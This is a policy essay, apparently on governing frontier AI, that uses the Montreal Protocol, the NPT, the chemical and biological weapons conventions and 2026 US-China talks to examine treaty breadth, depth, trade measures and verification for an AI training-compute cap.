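Diplomats often assume that a treaty can be broad or demanding but not both. Suppose all fifteen democracies would accept a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, while a sixteenth state will accept nothing below 10²⁷. If everyone has to agree on a single number, admitting the sixteenth state raises the cap tenfold and makes the agreement ineffective, because it would then permit that state's run of 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

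Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, explain why such a treaty might still look successful. They define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can easily comply with shallow agreements, so a high compliance rate may show only that the agreement required little of them.

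*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three authors, uses a mathematical model to study how a group should grow when states want different amounts of cooperation. If all the states found the group together, the reluctant ones lower the common level of cooperation. If the keenest states start alone and admit others as their preferences come closer, the group often ends up with deeper cooperation.

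This supports starting small, but not necessarily starting with democracies. The founders in the model are the states that most want a limit, and these may not include the United States, whose president opposed a slowdown in September 2026. The strategy also takes time, and a state outside a training cap could cause the catastrophe before it joins, whereas states waiting to join a trade agreement do no great harm.

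Gilligan (2004) challenges the trade-off itself in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* In his model, it arises only if every member must accept the same obligations. If obligations can differ, a reluctant state can join with a light one without the keen states lowering theirs. The fifteen could keep their cap of 10²⁶ while the sixteenth state promised only to report its training runs and stay below 10²⁷.

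Gilligan's solution of unequal duties works less well between rivals. The fifteen states would be letting the sixteenth train models with ten times as much compute as they could use for their own. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. The treaty was deep enough that dozens of large warships were scrapped. But Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. States might accept unequal duties more easily when those duties don't affect who wins the race, such as paying for inspections.

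In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off between depth and participation on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They broke depth into separate features and compared how many countries joined treaties with and without each one. Treaties with precise obligations tended to have fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions were not linked to lower participation. Treaties that offered assistance attracted substantially more members, and procedures for settling disputes also seemed to increase participation.

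A training cap is a very precise obligation, so this result is a warning for any AI treaty that depends on one. The finding on monitoring is more encouraging, but monitoring under environmental treaties often means governments report on themselves. Having foreign inspectors read a company's training code would be much more intrusive. Negotiators also drop provisions that would drive important states away, so existing treaties may make monitoring look more acceptable than it is.

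### Two weapons treaties with different results

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can be both broad and demanding. It came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, and inspectors visit their chemical plants. Any party can request a short-notice inspection of a site it suspects, a rule that Scher and colleagues copied for data centres. But no party to the Convention has ever requested such an inspection, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

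Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate something comparable. Experts began studying verification methods in 1992, and talks on a protocol started in 1995. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, received visits from inspectors, and faced investigations if another member accused them of cheating.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would endanger American biodefence work and trade secrets. The first objection was serious, because a small laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon with much the same equipment and clean up before inspectors arrive. The talks worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended them even though many close allies wanted to go on.

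A club of democracies would not have avoided this, because the United States would have been in it. Autocracies had also caused trouble, with Iran, for example, wanting looser export controls in return, but the decisive refusal did not come from them. Industry may explain more of the difference between the treaties. American chemical companies helped design inspections they could accept, while American drug companies campaigned against routine visits to their plants.

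Ryan concludes that governments should start designing AI verification early. Training runs that need 29,000 chips and the electricity to run them are easier for inspectors to find than germs, but that advantage shrinks if a run needs only 290 chips.

### What the two biggest powers have agreed so far

In late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. This is the closest arrangement yet to membership based on AI capability. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI globally, Guo replied that China still regarded the UN as the main channel (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.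 through inter-governmental dialogue*).

By November the two governments were still setting up the warning channel. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If the dialogue held a formal session by its deadline, neither side seems to have publicised it.

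Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Volný, China's account referred to keeping AI under human control but did not mention military limits. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024.

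This is a shallow agreement by the definition Downs and his co-authors use. Neither country had announced any plan to let software start a major military operation, so neither has clearly given anything up. Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or of when talks would begin.

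Washington is doing what the Chinese researchers accused Amodei of proposing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain". But Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* also reports that Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking. The two governments may want similar rules on that narrow subject.

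Ten weeks is not long for diplomacy of this kind. The United States and the Soviet Union began their first talks on limiting nuclear arms in November 1969 and signed the results in May 1972. But the slow start does count against the idea that agreements are weak because they have too many members, since this dialogue has only two and still lacks firm obligations.

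## How did the Montreal Protocol bring every state in?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It grew from two dozen signatories to every state in the world, and its obligations became much stricter as it grew. An AI agreement that began with a few members would also need to expand and become stricter. But the Protocol began with the largest producers of the chemicals, and it never required members to be democracies.

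### From 24 signatories to 196 parties

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and used to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

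Governments agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, but it committed them only to general cooperation and research. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They promised to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their production and consumption of three halons, which are used to put out fires.

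According to Dugoua (2021), high-income countries negotiated the deal, but the signatories that day included Ghana, which had a military government, and Kenya and Togo, which were one-party states. The Soviet Union signed in December, after winning a clause that let it count the output of CFC factories already in its five-year plan.

The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* counts 46 countries in the initial group, including all the major producers, and concludes that a successful agreement does not need broad participation immediately. Those 46 had signed the Protocol, but only about 30 countries had ratified it when it took effect on 1 January 1989. By September 1997 there were 163 parties. The 24 states still outside had about 120 million people between them and no significant CFC industry, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures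 in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). East Timor was the last to ratify, in September 2009, which brought the total to 196 parties and made the Protocol the first environmental treaty to achieve universal ratification.

Meanwhile the parties tightened the rules. At Copenhagen in 1992, developed countries agreed to stop producing and consuming nearly all CFCs by the end of 1995, instead of halving production and consumption by 1998. The parties could move quickly because the protocol has an unusual procedure for chemicals already on its list. Once they agree to speed up a chemical's timetable, the change binds every party six months later, without another round of ratification. A training cap that has to fall as methods improve would need a similar procedure.

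Adding a new chemical does require each state to ratify an amendment, and this was slower. By 1997 only 116 of the 163 parties had ratified the London Amendment of 1990, and only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment.

### Getting China and India to join

Developing countries used few CFCs when the Protocol was signed, but their use was growing. The OECD gives consumption of CFCs and halons in tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys:

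| Economy | 1986 | 1994 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 364,000 | About zero | −100% |
| European Community/Union | 343,000 | 39,700 | −88% |
| Japan | 135,000 | 19,700 | −85% |
| Russia | 129,000 | 32,600 (1993) | −75% |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 | +95% |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 | +15% |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 | +193% |

China's share of the total among the twenty economies on the full list rose from about 4% in 1986 to about 35% in 1994. If China had stayed out of the protocol and kept growing, it could eventually have undone much of what the founders achieved.

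The Protocol first offered developing countries more time. Those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals a head each year could meet each deadline ten years late. The limit was generous enough that China, with 1.1 billion people, could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, nearly as much as the United States used in 1986. A large developing country could therefore join and cut nothing for a decade. The delay also split the market, because only some countries had to cut CFCs at first. By 1997 African governments were asking for controls on imports of used refrigerators that still ran on CFCs.

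Even with extra time to comply, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, and China and India insisted on financial help. In London in June 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The Fund started with $160 million for 1991–93, and the parties agreed to add $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

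Developing countries also got a say over the Fund's money. They hold seven of the fourteen seats on its executive committee, and if the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the developing-country members and two-thirds of the developed-country members.

The sums were modest. Pledges for 1991–99 came to about $1.3 billion. In 1997 the World Bank had $250 million of projects to eliminate more than 50,000 tonnes of yearly use, at about $5,000 a tonne. Two UN agencies' projects cost $7,000 to $8,000 a tonne. At these prices, replacing the roughly 200,000 tonnes that developing countries still used would have cost $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

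### Rules for the states outside

The founders did not want to bind themselves while their competitors stayed free. The Protocol could therefore take effect only after at least eleven parties had ratified it, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. American industry used about a third of the world's CFCs, so without the United States almost every other consumer would have had to ratify.

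The same rule would work badly for AI. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, so it could bring a treaty with a two-thirds threshold into force almost alone. All the states except China would together have 90%. To make China's ratification necessary, negotiators would have to set the threshold above 90% or name China in the text.

Article 4 of the Protocol restricts trade with non-parties. Parties stopped importing the main CFCs and halons from them in January 1990 and stopped exporting to them in January 1993. A list of products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols, took effect in May 1992, and parties had a year to ban imports of these from non-parties. Parties also agreed to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to them. From 1993, an exporting party could no longer subtract sales to non-parties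 from its own consumption, which gave it a reason to urge its customers to join.

A state can escape the ban without joining. Under Article 4, the parties may trade with a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the Protocol's limits and has submitted data to prove it. The exemption depends on the state's conduct, not on whether it has ratified or how it chooses its rulers. Taiwan could not join because most states do not recognise it, but it followed the timetable for developed countries anyway, partly to protect its exports.

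The exemption also makes the ban easier to defend under trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to discriminate between each other's goods. According to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023), restrictions on non-parties should mirror those between parties, or they may count as discriminatory or protectionist. A club of democracies would probably find it harder to defend a ban on trade with autocracies that applied regardless of what those autocracies did. By 1997 no government had brought a formal trade dispute over the Protocol, though few governments remained outside it to do so.

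### Barrett's tipping point

Without a trade ban, a state does best if it keeps using CFCs while others give them up. Scott Barrett, the economist who wrote *Why Cooperate?*, argues that the ban changed this incentive. Each new member shrank the market left to outsiders until they had little choice but to join, as Inside Climate News explains in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017) traces the idea of a treaty with a tipping point to Barrett's work of 2003 and 2006.

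Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out the payoffs in a 2016 version of Barrett's model. In simplified form, there are *N* identical states. A state that gives up CFCs loses *c* and provides a benefit *b* to every state, including itself. The ban costs a state *g* for each country it can no longer trade with. If *z* other states have already joined:

value of joining = b(z + 1) − g(N − 1 − z)

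value of staying out = bz + c − gz

Joining is the better choice when

z > (N − 1)/2 + (c − b)/2g

With sixteen states, *c* = 10, *b* = 4 and *g* = 1, the right-hand side is 7.5 + 3, or 10.5, so a state joins only if at least eleven others have. Without a ban, giving up CFCs costs a state 10 and brings it 4, so it stays out however many others join. Yet each state would receive a benefit of 64 if all sixteen gave them up.

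Funding changes how many other states must join before a given state will. If a fund covers 4 of the 10, a state joins once nine others have. The OECD describes much the same sequence, in which the Multilateral Fund brought in China and India, and the trade ban then made membership the sensible choice for nearly everyone else.

The tipping point exists only for a state that can join or earn an exemption. If the sixteenth state is an autocracy and the other fifteen admit only democracies, a trade ban hurts it but gives it no reason to stop making CFCs. The ban can still be useful by cutting off supplies.

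Outsiders must also believe that members will carry out the trade ban, even though members would lose trade too. The threat was credible for CFCs because, without the ban, factories could have moved to non-parties and sold their products back to members. Barrett was more doubtful about climate policy, arguing that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol made enforcement difficult by bundling every sector and greenhouse gas into one agreement.

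South Korea is the OECD's main example of a state that the trade ban helped to persuade. Its production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching away from these chemicals were far above the aid it could expect. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol threatened their access to American and European markets. Korea joined in 1992.

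Electronics factories mostly used CFCs as a cleaning solvent, which left no trace in the finished product. The Protocol had required the parties to consider also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, but in 1993 they dropped the idea because inspectors could not tell which factories had used CFCs. The parties could therefore hardly have enforced the threat that worried Korea most. Korea also had other reasons to join, including the ten extra years it would get to comply and signs that multinational companies were abandoning CFCs.

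### What ratification dates reveal

*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) uses the dates on which states ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate whether one state's decision to join sped up or delayed ratification by others. It models the treaty as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join.

*The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of such research by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022), reports Wagner's finding that the effect shortened the average state's wait to join by 12%, or 208 days, from nearly five years. Trade ties seem to have mattered more than reputation or a sense of fairness, and reduced the wait by 11%. This supports Barrett's argument about the direction of the effect, but seven months is a small change. The average may also hide a few states, such as Korea, for which the ban was decisive.

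A comparison between treaties also suggests that trade influenced participation. Bellelli and colleagues report a study by Eric Neumayer of six treaties and 175 countries. How much a country traded was related to its participation only in the three treaties that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) also links trade liberalisation to faster ratification of the Protocol's amendments. Neither result proves that trade caused states to ratify, because open economies may differ from closed ones in other ways.

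A 2003 study cited in the survey found that states had only weak incentives to free-ride on the Montreal Protocol, which suggests that the ban mattered less than Barrett's model implies. If so, a similar ban might be less effective for a treaty that states had strong reasons to avoid.

Some of the evidence for later treaties comes from simulation. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) fits a model to ratification dates from 1980 to 2020. In the simulations, mechanisms that make joining more valuable with each new member lead to universal membership sooner.

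A 1992 study found that democracies were more likely to ratify the two ozone treaties, and Bellelli and colleagues found the same pattern in every later study of environmental treaties they reviewed. A treaty may therefore begin with mostly democratic members even if it is open to every state. Bringing in the others is harder, and the Protocol did it with money, extra time to comply and trade rules.

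### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

Some members broke the rules after they joined, including Russia, which was in breach in 1996. Smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year, and they could hide among legal traders because developed countries were still allowed to make some CFCs for developing ones. Many governments also reported late, and by August 1997 only 113 parties had submitted their figures for 1995.

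The Protocol's response to such failures is mild. A committee of ten parties hears each case, looks for an amicable solution and makes recommendations to the full membership, which can offer help or issue a caution. In Russia's case the parties mainly recommended international aid.

The most serious known breach came later and involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. China reported that it had stopped making CFCs in 2007, and every party had to stop by 2010, apart from small exemptions. But in May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

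Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. In 2019 another team combined frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how the wind carries pollution, and traced an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The team could not locate the rest, because many industrial regions have no station near enough. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

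Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and shut down illegal producers. In November 2019 the parties adopted a decision on the unexpected emissions, encouraging governments to find and prevent illegal production and report its causes, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. Global emissions were already falling, from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to the 2008–2012 average. Emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level. Most of the remaining emissions probably came from old foam and equipment.

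The breach happened despite China's membership, but membership gave other governments a rule to cite and Beijing a reason to act. Companies, rather than a state programme, seem to have been responsible, which made it easier for Beijing to cooperate. The correction was slow, though. More than five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication, long enough for a developer to complete eighteen consecutive forbidden training runs of 100 days each.

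### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI resembles CFCs most in being concentrated in a few states. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia accounted for about 85% of CFC consumption among the OECD's twenty economies in 1986. The United States and China have 82% of AI compute. But all the leading CFC producers, including the Soviet Union, took part in the Protocol from the start. An AI agreement without China would leave out the country with the second-largest AI industry.

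By share alone, that would be like a Montreal Protocol without Japan, which accounted for 12% of consumption on the same list. But Japan could have done only about 12% of the damage, so the founders could wait for smaller users to join. Waiting is much more dangerous with a weakest-link risk such as frontier AI.

Companies also expected to sell substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the main American producer, said in October 1986 that substitutes could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Rabe (2026) explains that some firms already held patents on the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in a treaty that would speed up their use. Many replacements turned out to be cheaper than CFCs. Texas Instruments changed how it made circuit boards and saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs.

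Before the Protocol, industry had insisted that there were no workable alternatives to CFCs, so governments have reason to doubt AI companies that say the same about the models a cap would restrict. But an AI company's customers want the capability that a cap would limit, whereas people who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and could use any safe coolant. Smaller or more specialised models could replace a frontier model for many tasks, though probably not for the hardest ones.

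Giving up CFCs was also cheap. American companies sold a little over $500 million of them a year in 1987, and pledges to the Multilateral Fund for its first nine years totaled about $1.3 billion. Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and developers will spend that only if they expect to earn more. In the sixteen-state example, raising the cost of restraint from 10 to 50 would push the tipping point to 30.5, so no state would join. The trade penalty would have to more than triple before joining was worthwhile for even the last state. Members could try to impose such a penalty by restricting trade in chips, the nearest AI counterpart to the chemicals.

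Monitoring is harder for AI too. CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a station in Hawaii can measure it without the source country's permission. A training run leaves no such trace, and although satellite images can show a large data centre in a state outside the agreement, they cannot show whether its chips are training a model above the cap or answering customers' questions. The Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply with its controls would be difficult to copy unless those states let inspectors in.

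CFCs offered no military advantage. Armed forces used halons to put out fires, but the Protocol allowed exemptions for essential uses, and commanders did not fear losing a war because a rival had more halons. A government that gave up CFCs early risked some extra expense. A government that gave up frontier AI while a rival continued might fear for its security, and no plausible payment from a fund would make up for that.

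Finally, there was time to persuade states to help protect the ozone layer. The Protocol took 22 years to reach universal membership and gave developing countries ten extra years to start complying. If AI training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed for the sixteenth state's training run would fall from 100,000 to two in ten years.

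## What did near-universal membership achieve against the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nearly all members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) have promised never to own the most powerful weapon in existence. This is a bigger sacrifice than giving up CFCs because it limits their military power. Even so, 191 states have joined. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Researchers disagree about how much the treaty helped keep the number low. One of the few states that did not join later supplied bomb technology to several members.

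### An unequal bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets members keep nuclear weapons only if they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so. India, which exploded its first device in 1974, could therefore join only by disarming.

Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire any. They also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they have not moved civilian nuclear material into a weapons programme. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five members with nuclear weapons promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Those five must not give their weapons to anyone or help others to build them, but they need not accept the same inspections.

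Many governments thought this unfair. Argentine critics called it "the disarmament of the disarmed," according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, and Argentina stayed out until 1995. The critics had a point, because the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s, and in January 2025 the United States and Russia still had about 90% of the world's 12,241 warheads, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports.

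The Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect only after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds threshold, by contrast, named no countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not need France or China to ratify it before it took effect, and both stayed out until 1992.

The count of 191 parties covers the UN's 193 members, the Holy See and Palestine, minus India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, which never joined. It still includes North Korea, which joined in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. It gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice with one day to go. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and needed to wait only one more day. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal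 was legally valid. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

### Democracies outside, autocracies inside

India and Israel were democracies when they refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while its members included the Soviet Union, Nicolae Ceaușescu's Romania and dozens of other autocracies. If the founders had admitted only democracies, India and Israel would still have been eligible even though they wanted nuclear weapons, and many states that were willing to do without them would have been excluded.

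So a democratic government does not guarantee that a state will accept limits on a dangerous technology. But India and Israel don't show that regime type is irrelevant. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Israel had fought repeated wars with its neighbours. An autocracy in either position might well have made the same choice. Sweden, a democracy with less to fear, gave up its weapons research and joined in 1970. The NPT also never required its members to be democracies, so it offers no direct evidence of how well a treaty among democracies alone would have worked.

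Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, note that statistical studies had repeatedly found little or no effect of regime type on whether states seek nuclear weapons. They argue that these studies went wrong by treating all non-democracies as one group. In a personalist dictatorship, where one ruler dominates the party, the army and the ministries, the leader is more likely to see a bomb as insurance for his own rule and has fewer colleagues who can stop him. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) takes Iraq and Libya as examples. Both were NPT members while they tried to get the bomb.

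If Way and Weeks are right, a test of democracy would exclude cautious one-party states along with reckless dictatorships. A test of personal rule would predict nuclear ambitions better, but it would be awkward to apply, since a ruler can take over a party long after his country has joined.

### Did joining change what states did?

Members have pursued nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but this is weak evidence that the treaty works, because states that do not want weapons may be more likely to join. Suppose 180 states do not want a bomb and all of them join. Another ten want one; five of them join to get help with reactors and five stay out. If the treaty had no effect and all ten started weapons programmes, 5 of the 185 members (2.7%) would have a programme, compared with all five non-members.

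This is the selection problem, which Von Stein raised about the IMF's rule on payments. It is worse here because almost every state joined the NPT, so researchers have only a handful of outsiders to compare with members. The treaty may also have influenced the outsiders, for example by reassuring them about their neighbours, and such a comparison would miss that effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in a 2016 study and still found that treaty membership made states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Earlier results were less clear. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, six of the 13 quantitative studies Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. This tally can mislead because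 many of the studies analyse the same few weapons programmes, but it does show that the statistics don't settle the matter.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes two ways the treaty could work. Inspections give governments better information about each other, which makes cheating riskier. A leader who has ratified the treaty may also face opposition at home for breaking it. CSIS adds that no country has made nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections.

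The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is impressive but partly due to luck. Iraq was a member with a large secret programme, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly but where they checked only the material Iraq had declared. The world learned how far Iraq had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples there. North Korea may have separated the plutonium for its first bombs before it left the treaty.

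American pressure also explains some of the restraint. South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s. The United States threatened to reconsider the alliance that protected the country from North Korea, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. The threat probably mattered more than the treaty, though it is hard to be sure. The treaty did give the United States a standard to insist on and inspectors to check that South Korea met it.

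### Pakistan's centrifuge salesman

A uranium bomb usually needs uranium that is about 90% uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. A centrifuge separates the two by spinning uranium gas very fast, and thousands of centrifuges in sequence can enrich uranium to 90%.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs home in 1975 and built Pakistan's enrichment plant with parts from European suppliers. From the late 1980s he sold the technology abroad.

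| Customer | Treaty status at the time | What the network supplied | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | Party since 1970 | Centrifuge designs and parts | Iran based its enrichment programme on them |
| North Korea | Party until its 2003 announcement | Centrifuges and designs | North Korea revealed an enrichment plant in 2010 |
| Libya | Party since 1975 | Centrifuge parts and a bomb design | Libya gave up its programme in December 2003 |

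All three customers belonged to the NPT when they started buying. The countries where Khan's partners worked were also members, including Switzerland, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, where a factory made centrifuge parts. The bomb design that Libya later handed over appeared to come from China, which had helped Pakistan in the early 1980s while both were outside the treaty.

American and British intelligence agencies, not inspectors, uncovered the network. In October 2003 they had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where officials found the Malaysian parts. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

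This leakage was slower than the kind an AI agreement might face. Khan's customers still had to build and run the centrifuges. Libya paid him for years but never produced a significant amount of enriched uranium. A state that obtained the parameters of a frontier model would need only enough chips to run it.

### An exporters' club and its exception for India

India had already shown that a state outside the treaty could exploit exports from treaty members. The plutonium for its 1974 explosion came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, seven exporting governments, including the Soviet Union and France, which was still outside the NPT, started what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group was useful because it brought together the states that made the equipment, whatever their politics or other treaty commitments.

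The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. Since 1992 they have agreed to sell major nuclear items only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to states that place all their nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. Because the rule restricts sellers, it affects states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty without needing their consent. It sets a condition on buyers' conduct, but the group's guidelines are political commitments that no court enforces. They also don't restrict suppliers that no member controls, such as A. Q. Khan.

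In September 2008 the group made an exception for India. The United States wanted to sell India reactors and had spent three years preparing the deal. India promised to open 14 of its 22 power reactors (some still under construction) to inspection, to continue its pause in nuclear testing, and to control its own exports. It kept its weapons and the other eight reactors outside inspection. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others resisted, but the United States pressed them hard and none of them blocked the consensus.

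The case for the exception is that India had handled its technology much more responsibly than Pakistan, and that inspectors gained access to more reactors. But India received benefits that other states had earned by giving up the bomb. It could also burn imported uranium in its civilian reactors and save its own for weapons. The Montreal Protocol exempts a non-party from its trade ban only if that state meets the Protocol's limits in full. India met some of the NPT's terms but ignored the central requirement to give up nuclear weapons.

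Shymanska's *The “Double Standard” of Nonproliferation* suggests that a state's political system affects how the United States treats its weapons programme, with some proliferators forgiven and others labelled "rogue states". India fits this account, but Washington also wanted a strong India to balance China, and it would be difficult to separate that motive from any regard for Indian elections. China took note of the exception the United States had won for India and kept selling reactors to Pakistan, on the grounds that an older contract covered them. The Indian exception made it harder to hold China to the rule.

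### A duty for every state

Khan's confession showed that even perfect membership would have left a gap, because the NPT binds states and his network consisted largely of private traders. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in response on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires every state to refuse to help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to make such activity a crime, to control its exports and to secure its dangerous materials. The resolution is binding, so these duties also apply to India, Israel and Pakistan.

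All 15 members of the Council voted for the resolution, including China and Russia, which could each have vetoed it, and Pakistan, which held a temporary seat. China had first insisted that the United States remove language about interdiction (intercepting suspicious cargo). The five permanent members could support the resolution fairly easily because it did not limit their own arsenals and they all feared nuclear terrorism.

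The duties apply to every state, but enforcement is weak. A committee collects reports from governments and arranges help for those that ask. It has no inspectors, and many states still lack some of the required laws. Several governments also objected to 15 states writing laws for everyone else.

An AI version of Resolution 1540 could require every state to outlaw unlicensed training runs above some cap. The resolution defines a non-state actor as one that does not act under a state's lawful authority, so copying that definition would exempt any AI company with a government licence. The United States and China would both have to agree to anything stricter.

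### Iran and the failed review of 2026

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026, diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks in New York and could not agree on an eight-page text. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes much of the deadlock to a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and complained that the drafters had dropped a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

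The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. The United States prevented agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. All the treaty's obligations remain in force, so the 2026 conference president, Do Hung Viet, seems to have gone too far in calling the latest result "disastrous for this regime". In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) draws the narrower lesson that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes. But requiring consensus among so many states allows one dispute to block agreement on everything else. According to Geo News, negotiators failed to agree even after removing any mention of North Korea's weapons from the text.

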